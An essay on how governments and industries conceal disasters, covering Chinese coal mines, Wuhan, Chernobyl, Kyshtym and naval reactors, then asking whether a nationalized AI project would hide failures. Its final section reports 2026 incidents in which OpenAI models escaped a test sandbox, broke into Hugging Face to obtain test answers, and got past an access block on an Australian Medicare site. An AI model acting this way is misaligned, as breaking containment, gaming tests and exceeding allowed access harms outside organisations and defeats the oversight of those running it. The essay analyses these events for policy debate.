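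China Labour Bulletin's *China's annual coal mine death toll falls below 1,000* gives the government less credit and attributes the latest drop in deaths to lower production. But output fell by only about 2.5 percent that year, and in 2012 the official death rate per tonne fell by a third while output rose. Lower production may explain part of that year's drop, but it can't explain the decline since 2002.

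The Chinese government therefore made a very dangerous industry much safer without giving up power. Miners' deaths embarrassed the government, but it could blame them on local officials and greedy owners, and it could measure progress with a single number. It is less clear whether the same methods would work for a disaster that happens once in thirty years, or one for which national leaders are responsible.

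### Wuhan, and a tanker of cooking oil

*Public Health Crises In Comparison* (2021) describes how China improved its health system and reformed its epidemic laws after SARS. COVID-19 tested these reforms, and public bodies were again in charge. On 30 December 2019, doctors in Wuhan, including Li Wenliang, an eye specialist, warned colleagues in private messages about patients with an illness like SARS. The city's health commission announced 27 cases the next day, much faster than Guangdong had acted in 2003, but said there was no clear evidence that the disease spread between people. Police made Li sign a statement that he had spread false information.

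Wuhan reported no new cases for more than a week in the first half of January, while the city and provincial legislatures were meeting. National officials also took part in the concealment. On 3 January the National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish findings about the virus without permission. On 14 January its head told provincial officials in a private teleconference that the outbreak was the most serious challenge since SARS. The public heard on 20 January that the disease was spreading from person to person, and three days later the government closed off the city of 11 million.

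Huang's *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak* finds that China had made real progress in detecting diseases since SARS. It also finds a similar pattern of cover-up and inaction, in which local leaders and health authorities seem to have played a larger part. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said on television that he could release information only with authorization from above. He had an interest in sharing the blame, but Chinese law did limit what a city could announce. His account and Huang's can both be true, since a local official who expects trouble for speaking has little reason to ask for permission.

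A smaller scandal in 2024 involved both a state company and a private one. In July the *Beijing News*, which the city's Communist Party controls, reported that tanker trucks were carrying fuel made from coal and then cooking oil, with no cleaning in between. Its reporter had followed trucks to plants belonging to Sinograin, the state grain stockpiler, and Hopefull, a private food company. Drivers called the practice an open secret. Readers began tracing the trucks' journeys from public data, and censors removed some of their posts. The central government sent investigators, who confirmed the main findings in August, and the authorities fined both companies.

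## Military secrecy and weapons origins as a third explanation

Hardly any of the concealment in China involved weapons, but British and American officials stayed silent longest about military work. They withheld the full Windscale report for thirty years and kept quiet about Hanford's iodine releases for forty. Perhaps secrecy itself matters more than state ownership or authoritarian rule. The Chernobyl reactor is a good test of this because its designers belonged to the ministry that made the Soviet Union's nuclear bombs.

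### Learning only from your own mistakes

*Chernobyl: The Inevitable Results of Secrecy* (1992) is by Alexander Shlyakhter, who had worked at a nuclear physics institute in Leningrad, and Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who talked his way into the Vienna meeting where Soviet scientists explained the accident. They argue that when accidents are kept secret, engineers can learn only from their own mistakes. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the fatal test, said he hadn't known about earlier accidents at reactors of the same type.

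They also argue that secrecy harmed public health and destroyed trust. In early May 1986, private individuals in south-eastern Belorussia tried to warn people not to give children milk, and the authorities stopped them because the warnings might cause panic. Doctors in Ukraine and Belorussia weren't allowed to mention radiation in their diagnoses. When officials later gave fairly reassuring estimates of radiation doses, many people didn't believe them.

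Almost none of these examples concern weapons. Shlyakhter and Wilson trace the secrecy to a Russian habit about three hundred years old, and call excessive secrecy characteristic of all totalitarian regimes. So they mostly describe regime censorship, and their evidence doesn't show that military secrecy was to blame. "Inevitable" is also too strong a word for the Chernobyl accident. They say that an accident rarely has a single cause, so more than one change could prevent it. If so, better control rods might have prevented this one even in a very secretive country.

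### A reactor from the weapons ministry

The Soviet Union hid its nuclear weapons program behind the dull name of the Ministry for Intermediate Sized Machinery. The ministry made plutonium in graphite reactors cooled by water flowing through channels, and the RBMK had the same basic layout. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* traces the concept back to the graphite pile that American scientists built in Chicago in 1942 at the start of their bomb project.

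According to the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), Boris Shcherbina, who headed the government's commission on the accident, told the Politburo on 3 July 1986 that the decision to use such reactors for electricity dated from 1956. He said people had assumed the power reactor was as reliable as the "industrial" ones, the Soviet term for reactors that made plutonium. Yefim Slavsky, the weapons minister, told the same meeting that his ministry had dozens of reactors of this type and that the first had run for thirty years without trouble.

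Experience with military reactors also shaped Soviet attitudes to safety. A Soviet commission's report in the IAEA volume quotes scientists who had advised on the RBMK as admitting that years of accident-free operation of military reactors had led to a deep-rooted belief that correct instructions were enough to guarantee safety. The RBMK's designers accordingly left operators some jobs that automatic equipment should have done. Secrecy may have helped to create this confidence, since few engineers could have known how safe the military sites were. Shlyakhter and Wilson note that data on high radiation doses among workers at one of these sites, near Chelyabinsk, had only recently come out.

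But many civilian reactors have military origins. The reactor at Three Mile Island was a type that the US Navy had developed for submarines. The Soviet reactors at Loviisa are the same general type, which the Soviet navy also used. Military origins alone therefore can't explain why one design was so much more dangerous than the others.

### Steam, graphite and eighteen seconds

In most Western reactors, water both cools the fuel and slows down the neutrons, which have to be slow to keep the chain reaction going. If the water boils away, the reaction dies down. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons, and the water affects the reaction mainly by absorbing some of them. When the water turns to steam, more neutrons survive and the reaction speeds up. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, so this effect is known as a positive void coefficient.

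The size of this effect matters because most neutrons appear at the instant an atom splits, but a small fraction, written β, appear seconds later and give the controls time to work. If a disturbance boosts the reaction by more than β, the reaction can grow without these late neutrons, and the power can multiply in a fraction of a second. The RBMK's designers had calculated that a complete loss of cooling water would give a temporary boost of about 2β, after which the reactor would shut itself down. Calculations in 1980 put the boost at about 5β, enough for a runaway.

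The designers also had measurements from the Leningrad plant, where tests from 1973 onward showed that the void coefficient was slightly negative with fresh fuel but became strongly positive as the fuel aged and the operators removed the extra absorbers. According to the Soviet commission, the designers had accepted a high value to get more energy out of each load of fuel. That was an economic decision, which secrecy doesn't explain.

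The control rods had a separate fault. About 4.5 meters of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod. When the rod was fully withdrawn, this graphite sat in the middle of the seven-meter core, with 1.25 meters of water above and below it. As the rod began to move in, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there grew stronger until the absorbing part arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds. An early design from 1965 had absorbers as long as the core, but in the final version most were only five meters long.

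The danger depended on how many rods were already partly in the core, which operators measured in "equivalent rods". The rules set a minimum of 15. An emergency shutdown took effect strongly with about 30, but with only seven it made the reaction stronger for the first eight seconds. Shcherbina told the Politburo that the number had fallen to between six and eight during the test.

The operators knew the minimum but thought it was meant to keep the power even across the core. The computer that calculated the number stood about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce it. Even the station's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, told the Politburo that he hadn't known the reason for the limit of 15, and that he and his staff had been confident the emergency button was very reliable.

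### What the plants heard after Leningrad and Ignalina

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel broke in the first RBMK, at Leningrad, and the plant released radioactive material. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect, but the weapons ministry set up a commission whose members understood that the reactor's design was involved. In May 1976 they asked for more research on what happened when the cooling water boiled, and the Kurchatov Institute, the ministry's scientific adviser on the reactor, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system, which Chernobyl still didn't have ten years later.

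The ministry didn't tell the people running the other RBMK plants the real causes. In September 1982 a fuel channel also failed in Chernobyl's Unit 1, and Bryukhanov told the Politburo that the situation had been essentially the same as in 1986. The chief engineer lost his job over the 1982 accident, but the power ministry's investigation failed to establish the cause.

News of the control rod problem did reach the plants. In late 1983, startup tests revealed it at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. The design institute then told all the RBMK plants that it intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. But nobody put the limit into the operating rules or explained the danger to the crews, and the IAEA advisers concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten". The proposed limit might not have prevented the accident,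 because it would still have let operators run the reactor with only three to five equivalent rods in the core.

Secrecy explains the lost lesson of Leningrad fairly well. The warning about the rods looks more like the one that never reached Three Mile Island. In that case, the people who knew about the danger didn't make sure anyone acted on it, but they weren't keeping it secret. The IAEA advisers thought many people had assumed that the dangerous conditions would never occur, and engineers can make that mistake in an open country too.

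### From the Politburo to Vienna

Shcherbina blamed the operators most, but he also told the Politburo that "RBMK reactors are potentially dangerous". His experts expected an international inspection to "ostracize" the design, and he recommended against building new stations with it. He reported 1,042 emergency shutdowns at Soviet power reactors in five years, 104 of them at Chernobyl. Slavsky's deputy, Alexander Meshkov, insisted that the reactor was safe if operators followed the rules, and Gorbachev accused him of shifting all the blame onto the people who ran the station. The National Security Archive attributes the unusually open quarrel to glasnost.

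Some of those at the Politburo session on Chernobyl blamed the weapons ministry's isolation. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986) quotes the party secretary Vladimir Dolgikh complaining of its "super-secretiveness". When Gorbachev said that the ministry had escaped all control, he was partly excusing himself and his colleagues, since the party's leaders had approved the nuclear program and appointed the ministers. But if he was even partly right, military secrecy had kept information from the rulers as well as the public.

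The leaders also had to decide what to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency. The power minister, Anatoly Mayorets, said that foreign publications had already modeled the accident, and asked whether they should now "present lies to the IAEA". Gorbachev said that they should keep nothing secret unless it was specifically military.

In August, Soviet scientists told foreign experts in Vienna less about the reactor than the Politburo had heard. Their report was still franker than any earlier Soviet account of a nuclear accident, and it admitted some of the design flaws. But according to Nuclear Engineering International, the head of the delegation, Valery Legasov, argued that only flagrant violations by the operators could have turned these flaws into a disaster.

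| Subject | What operators knew before the accident | What Shcherbina told the Politburo in July | What foreign experts heard in Vienna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam speeding up the reaction | Not how strong the effect became with few rods in the core | It was twice as strong as the designers had expected | The effect was real, but dangerous only because of the crew's violations |
| Rods strengthening the reaction as they entered | No explanation of the danger | The rods had this flaw | Nothing |
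| Running below 700 megawatts of heat | No rule against it | A new rule now required an immediate shutdown | The rules had forbidden it all along |

The claim in the last row is the most misleading, because the rule that the crew supposedly broke hadn't existed. Soviet experts made this claim about 700 megawatts orally in the week after the meeting. Some of them may have been mistaken, but the Politburo had heard roughly two months earlier that the rule was new.

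Western analysts worked out the rod problem for themselves. When some of them tried to reproduce the power surge from the Soviet figures, the steam effect alone wasn't strong enough, so they suggested the rods as another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect at a conference in 1987. The IAEA's advisers wrote in 1992 that their first report would have been different if they had known about it. Dyatlov, who by then had been convicted and was trying to clear his name, objected in Nuclear Engineering International that even the revised report was wrong about where the water had begun to boil.

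The delegation had also removed from its report about six pages on contamination in Belorussia and Russia, about 100 km north-east of the plant. One member later said Legasov had told him to take them out and had claimed to be following orders from above. Shlyakhter and Wilson report that, according to the physicist Andrei Sakharov, Legasov told the Soviet Academy of Sciences, "I did not lie in Vienna; but I did not tell the whole truth."

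By Gorbachev's own standard, neither the rods nor the contaminated farmland should have been secret. A foreign army could hardly have used information about either. By leaving them out, the delegation protected the ministry, the nuclear industry and the country's reputation. Military secrecy therefore better explains how the ministry escaped outside criticism before the accident than what the delegation left out afterwards.

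### Why the reactor was more than a military leftover

Schmid (2015), in *Producing Power*, a history based on Russian archives and interviews with industry veterans, argues against any simple explanation of the Chernobyl accident. Different people blamed the operators, the reactor's design or the Soviet style of management, and she examines what each group took for granted about technology and the state. She traces the nuclear industry to both the weapons program and the older Soviet campaign to bring electricity to the whole country, so an account based only on weapons is incomplete.

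The way officials chose Chernobyl's reactor supports her. In 1967 planners had three designs to choose from, and the RBMK had the worst engineering and economic figures. In 1968 the power and weapons ministries jointly picked a gas-cooled reactor instead. They switched to the RBMK in June 1969 because its equipment was easier to get. They could have built something else, so they didn't simply inherit the RBMK from the military. The weapons program probably still influenced the choice, since decades of building similar reactors would help explain why this design was further along than the others.

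Under a 1966 decree, the weapons ministry designed the reactors but the power ministry ran the stations. At the Politburo session, the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, said that nuclear power had spread beyond Slavsky's weapons ministry but that the ministry's discipline hadn't spread with it. In his view, the stations were dangerous partly because they had become less military. Mayorets proposed to "militarize this service", and Gorbachev wanted discipline to match that of the armed forces. Ryzhkov's account is too favorable to the weapons ministry, which had designed the faulty rods and had serious accidents at its own sites.

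### A secret that Moscow and Washington both kept

The worst of those accidents happened on 29 September 1957 at Mayak, a plutonium plant near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals. The cooling system on a tank of liquid radioactive waste failed, and the tank exploded. Most of the waste fell nearby, but about two million curies drifted north-east over farms and villages. The authorities evacuated about 10,000 people over the next two years without telling them the real reason. The Soviet government admitted the accident in 1989.

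The CIA learned of the disaster within a few years and didn't make it public. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist exiled in London, described it in *New Scientist*, and the chairman of the UK Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The CIA released some of its documents the next year, after a Freedom of Information Act request. It may have stayed silent to protect its sources. Critics suspected it wanted to protect the American nuclear industry, which is possible but unproven.

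Kyshtym is good evidence that secrecy can produce the same silence under opposite political systems, but the two governments weren't equally at fault. Moscow had caused the accident and was responsible for the people living near the plant. Neither was true of the CIA, though its silence may have deprived Americans of a useful warning, since Hanford also stored radioactive waste in tanks. The CIA's silence also ended about twelve years sooner because of the Freedom of Information Act.

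Mayak's other dangers stayed secret from the public after Chernobyl. According to Chernyaev, Filipp Bobkov, a senior KGB official, told the Politburo in July 1986 that a hurricane or tornado over a contaminated lake near Chelyabinsk would be a tragedy for the whole region. In 1967 the wind had already blown radioactive dust from the shores of a waste lake at Mayak over the surrounding countryside.

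### Secret reactors with a good record

The US Navy's reactors suggest that secrecy doesn't always make technology dangerous. The government owns them, much of their design is classified, and the Navy's own nuclear office, which is also part of the Energy Department, judges whether they are safe. The office says they have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a reactor accident. Outsiders can't fully check this, but a large radioactive release in a foreign harbor would be hard to hide. Two American nuclear submarines, *Thresher* and *Scorpion*, sank in the 1960s. The Navy didn't blame a reactor accident for either loss, though the automatic shutdown of *Thresher*'s reactor may have kept the submarine from surfacing.

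Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the U.S. Navy's nuclear propulsion program for more than thirty years, interviewed its officers himself and demanded reports of even small problems. His office passed the lessons on to other crews. The Navy therefore kept information from outsiders but shared it with reactor operators, whereas the Soviet authorities hid the Leningrad accident from both. The Navy also had a strong reason to be careful, because one bad accident could have closed ports to its ships.

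The Soviet navy's reactors were also secret and state-owned, and they had a much worse record. In 1961 a coolant leak on the submarine K-19 gave eight of its crew fatal doses of radiation. In August 1985, eight months before Chernobyl, a reactor exploded during refueling near Vladivostok and killed ten people. The defense minister, Sergei Sokolov, told the Politburo in July 1986 that an inspection had found that the radiation situation on submarines was bad.

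Secrecy and state ownership can't explain the difference between the two navies, because both had them. The regime may be part of the explanation, since Rickover had to justify his program to Congress every year. He was also an unusually demanding manager, and the Soviet navy was in a hurry to catch up. Democracy didn't prevent every accident at American military reactors. In January 1961 a small Army reactor in Idaho exploded when someone pulled its central control rod out too far by hand, and all three operators died.

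### Disasters with no military secrets

The Soviet government also hid disasters that had nothing to do with weapons. On 13 March 1961 a dam gave way above Kurenivka, a district of Kiev, and a wave of mud and water buried homes and a tram depot. The dam held back brick-factory waste that the city had been pumping into the ravine of Babi Yar. The official death toll was 145, but some later estimates are around 1,500. The authorities restricted news of the disaster and played down its size.

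On 20 October 1982, football fans were crushed on a staircase at the Luzhniki stadium in Moscow near the end of a European match. A Moscow newspaper briefly reported an accident with some injuries. Soviet readers learned how serious it was only in 1989, when a sports newspaper claimed that as many as 340 people had died, compared with the official count of 66.

Soviet officials covered up deaths at a waste site in a ravine and on an icy stadium staircase. Neither place held military secrets, so a cover-up doesn't require military secrecy. But the state ran the waste site and owned the stadium, so these cases can't show whether authoritarian rule or state ownership was responsible. British police also hid their mistakes after the Hillsborough stadium disaster of 1989, but the public knew that day that dozens of people had died, because reporters and television cameras were there and no censor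 could stop them.

### A separate cause, or a way to hide things?

Military secrecy probably made little difference to what ordinary Soviet citizens could find out. Even if the government had declassified everything about the RBMK in 1975, the party could still have censored the news from Leningrad, as it had the news from Kurenivka. The regime kept secrets from the public mainly to protect itself.

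Military secrecy did more harm inside the Soviet state, where other ministries, independent scientists and even the Politburo found it harder to question what the weapons ministry was doing. Without that secrecy, a closed regime might have discovered the reactor's faults sooner and ordered repairs, much as China's leaders made coal mines safer once they wanted to.

In a democracy, military secrecy is more clearly a cause in its own right. The press, the courts and voters can normally expose a dangerous plant, but a secrecy law keeps them away from it. Officials then have more reason to hide a failure, as in the earlier decision model. State ownership makes hiding it easier, because the government that owns a weapons plant also decides what to classify, whereas a private company can hide its records but can't make publishing them a crime.

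Military secrecy and weapons origins don't make a plant unsafe if its operators have the facts and someone can force a repair. Even without a free press or elections, the authorities could have told the RBMK crews about the Leningrad accident in a secret circular. The designers' message about the control rods did reach the plants, but Chernobyl's rods stayed unchanged because no regulator was strong enough to make the designers replace them.

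## Would a nationalized AI project in a democracy behave like a closed regime?

Hanford's managers kept its releases of radioactive iodine secret for forty years under elected governments, because they were making weapons and the law allowed the secrecy. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may also prove to be a weapon, and since 2024 several writers and politicians have predicted or demanded US government control of it. Their plans differ widely, with one resembling Hanford and another a public water company.

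### What people mean by nationalizing AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a book-length essay called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have its own project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do knowledge work at least as well as people. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the leading companies would merge, more or less voluntarily. He doesn't think the government needs to own them. He compares the arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, so it would be close to the contractor-operated model at Rocky Flats.

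The US government may already have the legal power to create a nationalized AI project. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the Defense Production Act might let the president compel companies to accept contracts and control the supply of computing power, which could effectively ban training the most advanced models outside the project. But the government may not want to nationalize AI. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, and that governments mostly buy them. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's forecast makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. Kannegieter (2024) thinks Aschenbrenner's assumptions about how soon AGI will arrive need more scrutiny.

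Senator Bernie Sanders wants public ownership for different reasons. His bill of 18 June 2026 would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax and put it in a public fund. Seven commissioners would use the voting shares to block decisions that hurt Americans, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate them from names that Congress provides. Sanders also promised the government equal representation on each company's board in the newspaper essay announcing the plan, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. Schena (2026) reports that about seven in ten Americans supported the transfer in a June survey.

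The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) said in June that there were better ways to reach the senator's goals. In August, they proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. National laboratories would develop the models under congressional oversight, and organizations similar to local water or power utilities would run the computers. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalization without waiting for a crash. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control.

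The government has moved towards soft nationalization, in which state control grows without a transfer of title. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization has already begun, because it usually starts with shareholdings, subsidies and dependence on government orders. OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5 percent of its stock, worth about $42.6 billion, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* gives the total as of early December, which included miners and chipmakers, and says President Trump was reportedly considering a stake in Nvidia, whose chips train most leading models.

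Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that the federal government control large AI companies without owning them. Under the framework she released on 1 October, these companies would need a charter from Congress, and their executives would certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

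| Proposal | Who would own the developers | Would the work be secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project, June 2024 | Possibly still private companies | Yes |
| Senator Sanders's bill, June 2026 | Half public, half private | Not as proposed |
| Schneier and Nathan Sanders's laboratories, August 2026 | The public | No, they want open models |
| Jayapal's charters, October 2026 | Private companies | Not as proposed |
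| Ackerman's nationalization, October 2026 | The government | Probably, if the government treats AI as a weapon |
| Soft nationalization, already under way | Mostly private companies | Mainly for military work |

### What the critics fear

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects all state ownership, even small stakes. He expects officials to favor certain companies and companies to focus on pleasing politicians. One of his examples is U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used its special share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. This is the soft budget constraint that Kornai described. Politicians who keep an unprofitable steel mill open might also be reluctant to stop an AI project that safety staff wanted to shut down.

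Thierer quotes David Sacks, whom he calls Trump's AI czar, warning that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". Both men worry most that a government with power over an AI company could influence the information people get from its models, which Thierer compares to the Chinese Communist Party's control of truth. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* adds that state ownership could make today's leading companies permanent. It gives the example of Facebook, which many politicians thought too dominant to leave alone before the share of American teenagers using it fell from 71 to 32 percent in about eight years.

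Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) finds such objections unconvincing. Most of them concern innovation and free speech, and don't show that a state project would hide accidents. For that, Hanford and Chernobyl suggest a more specific argument:

1. The government would classify the project.
2. Outsiders could then no longer detect its failures. An AI that misbehaves in a closed building need not release anything like the fallout that set off the alarms at Forsmark.
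3. The only inspectors would work for the state that ran the project.
4. Officials would therefore hide failures, and the project would repeat them.

The argument works only if all four steps are true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 percent.

### Would the government classify it?

Aschenbrenner's project would certainly be secret, and his reason for secrecy is better than most of those officials gave in the earlier cases. A trained AI model is a set of computer files, so a spy who copies the files has the model. A foreign army could use a stolen model, whereas it could hardly have used the facts about Chernobyl's control rods. Aschenbrenner wants the researchers to undergo extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and to have less freedom to leave.

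Reports of AI failures can also be sensitive themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a commercial program for storing software packages. Publishing the details before the maker fixed the flaw could have helped criminals attack the maker's other customers. An official in a classified project would therefore nearly always have a respectable reason to withhold a failure report. Hanford's managers had the same excuse for not publishing their figures on contaminated fish.

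Schneier and Nathan Sanders instead want models that are "open, transparent and responsive" to the public. But the term "national laboratory" also covers Los Alamos, which makes plutonium pits. If an open laboratory produced a model that could break into foreign military networks, the armed forces would probably ask Congress to classify it. Schneier and Sanders mention that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs, which shows that state ownership needn't lead to secrecy. But a government has little reason to classify a model until it is among the most powerful in the world.

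Private ownership wouldn't prevent classification, since the government can classify work that companies do under contract. Military use and the fear of theft are better predictors of secrecy than ownership. Classification is close to certain for Aschenbrenner's project, but Senator Sanders's fund could own half of every AI company without any of their work being classified.

### What outsiders noticed in 2026

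Two recent incidents at OpenAI, a private company, show how well outsiders can now detect AI failures. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced. According to OpenAI (2026), the test computers could reach only an internal store of software packages. The models broke through that store to the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into it to get them.

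Hugging Face detected the intruder and stopped it. On 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI publicly identified the models as its own. The company said its security team had found the activity internally. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, dates the intrusion to 11 July, about ten days before OpenAI confirmed its part to Hugging Face.

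The other incident happened earlier, on 18 June (19 June in Australia), but took longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicine for an internal test when a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked its access to some of the information. The agent got around the block. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI discovered the breach during the review it began after the Hugging Face attack.

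| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the public heard | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Around 11 July | By 21 July at the latest | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for the culprit | The victim, then OpenAI |
| Use of accounts on four other services during that attack | July | By 28 July | 28 July | OpenAI, during its review |
| Medicare website | 18 June | By 12 August | Late September | The Australian government, after an email from OpenAI |

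OpenAI waited about four weeks after logging the Medicare breach before it told Australia on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox for reporting security problems. It said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Australian government was slow too, taking nine days to get the email to the prime minister's office. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the dates from documents presented to parliament in November.

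This isn't a good record for private ownership. The victim of one attack disclosed it before OpenAI did, and OpenAI found the other breach only because that attack had prompted it to check. Both cases come from one company, although ITPro describes them as part of a string of incidents across the industry. The harm was also small, so neither case shows what a company would do if disclosing the truth could ruin it.

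The Hugging Face attack weakens the second step of the argument, because an AI that breaks out may leave traces on other people's computers. But noticing an attack is easier than identifying the attacker. In 1986 the Swedes could use the wind to trace the fallout to the Soviet Union. Hugging Face, by contrast, knew that an AI had attacked it but had to wait for OpenAI to come forward. If the agents had belonged to a secret government project, officials could have said nothing and let Hugging Face blame criminals or a foreign country. In Australia, outsiders didn't notice the breach until OpenAI told them.

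Outsiders also need tools to investigate, as Edward Martell did at Rocky Flats. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze, but the safety filters on leading commercial models blocked it from examining the attack code. It used an open-weight model instead, which anybody can download and run. If a national project kept everyone else from training powerful models, outsiders might have only models too weak to investigate the project, even if nobody intended that.

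Commercial release helps too, because a public model has many users who can report strange behavior, while a classified one might have a few thousand. But private companies also have models that outsiders never see. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

### Who would inspect it?

An American AI project would be part of the same state as its inspectors, but parts of that state can investigate one another. GAO read the secret passages of the Green Run report, and the FBI raided an Energy Department plant. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Republican chairman of a House committee released records that month showing that a Republican administration had approved nearly 880,000 AI chips for Chinese buyers. A Soviet legislator couldn't have done any of this before glasnost.

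These checks work less well on secret projects. Aschenbrenner himself notes that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, although a few congressional leaders learned of it in 1944. He suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials. The government can ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal military secrets. Inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from within, can often see classified material, but the president can remove them, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. The Energy Department has recently refused to give information to the safety board for its weapons plants, even though the board has a legal right to ask for it.

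Employees who warn the public are another check. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit in September 2026 and said publicly that his company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", as Ackerman recounts. Someone who published details from a classified project could go to prison. They could lawfully report a danger to an inspector general or to certain members of Congress, but those officials might not be free to tell anyone else. James Stone did get the FBI to act on his warnings about Rocky Flats, but it took years.

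The earlier decision model can show how much these checks matter. Suppose a failure can come to light in three independent ways. An outsider notices it with probability *o*, an insider reveals it with probability *i*, or a separate inspector finds and reports it with probability *s*. The overall chance of exposure is then

q = 1 − (1 − o)(1 − i)(1 − s).

If the extra penalty for a cover-up equals the penalty for admitting the failure, an official will hide the failure whenever *q* is below one half. The numbers below are invented.

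| Developer | Outsider, *o* | Insider, *i* | Inspector, *s* | Chance of exposure, *q* | Official's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private company without an inspector | 50% | 30% | 0% | 65% | Admit |
| Classified project that inspects itself | 10% | 10% | 0% | 19% | Hide |
| Classified project with a weak inspector | 10% | 10% | 30% | 43% | Hide |
| Classified project with a strong inspector | 10% | 10% | 70% | 76% | Admit |

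On these numbers, only a strong inspector can make up for the loss of outsiders and whistleblowers. The three chances may not be independent in practice, because an administration that punishes whistleblowers is also likely to obstruct inspectors. All three chances would then fall together.

State shareholding creates a conflict of interest, even without classification. Senator Sanders's office values his fund at about $7 trillion and suggests paying out 5 percent a year, or just over $1,000 for each American. If a company admitted a serious failure and AI stocks fell by a fifth, everyone's payment could drop by about $200. The commissioners who are supposed to block dangerous decisions would also have to answer for that loss. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that under the current stakes "the referee now has a personal stake in the teams". Kalash sees the same conflict in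 a government that is shareholder, customer and regulator at once. He would accept public stakes only if a separate fund held them with little or no voting power, whereas Sanders wants the voting power.

Private developers already do much of their own inspecting. OpenAI asked two research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze the Hugging Face attack, and the firms published 91 pages of analysis. But OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the days between the attack and OpenAI's announcement, and the Medicare breach in June. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that leading companies have since promised the White House to each hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. An auditor hired by the company it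 audits is better than none, but less independent than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was at Three Mile Island.

But these companies do face outside pressure. In July, other AI executives publicly demanded details of the attack while OpenAI's president avoided reporters' questions, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI published its technical report about a month later. A secret government project would have no competitors who knew enough to ask such questions, just as Macmillan had no nuclear experts to consult outside the Atomic Energy Authority.

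### Would it repeat its failures?

A project can hide its failures from the public and still learn from them, as the US Navy did with its reactors. One merged laboratory might learn faster than several competing companies. The warning from Davis-Besse got lost partly because it had to pass between companies. AI companies also have commercial reasons not to tell each other what went wrong. In Aschenbrenner's project, everyone building the most advanced systems could read the same report the next day.

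Secret programs tend to divide up information so that each person knows only what the job requires. This protects against spies, but it can also keep warnings from the people who need them, as it did at Chernobyl. If a nationalized AI project did the same, outsiders who need to repair their own systems, such as Hugging Face or the Australian government, would be the last to hear the warnings.

The 2026 incidents also show that failures can repeat without any cover-up. In the Medicare breach, an agent looking for an answer went around a block, and three weeks later other agents did something similar on a far larger scale. OpenAI couldn't learn from the Medicare breach in July because it found the breach only after the Hugging Face attack became public. A secret project might never face the public pressure that helped uncover the Medicare breach, even after a second failure.

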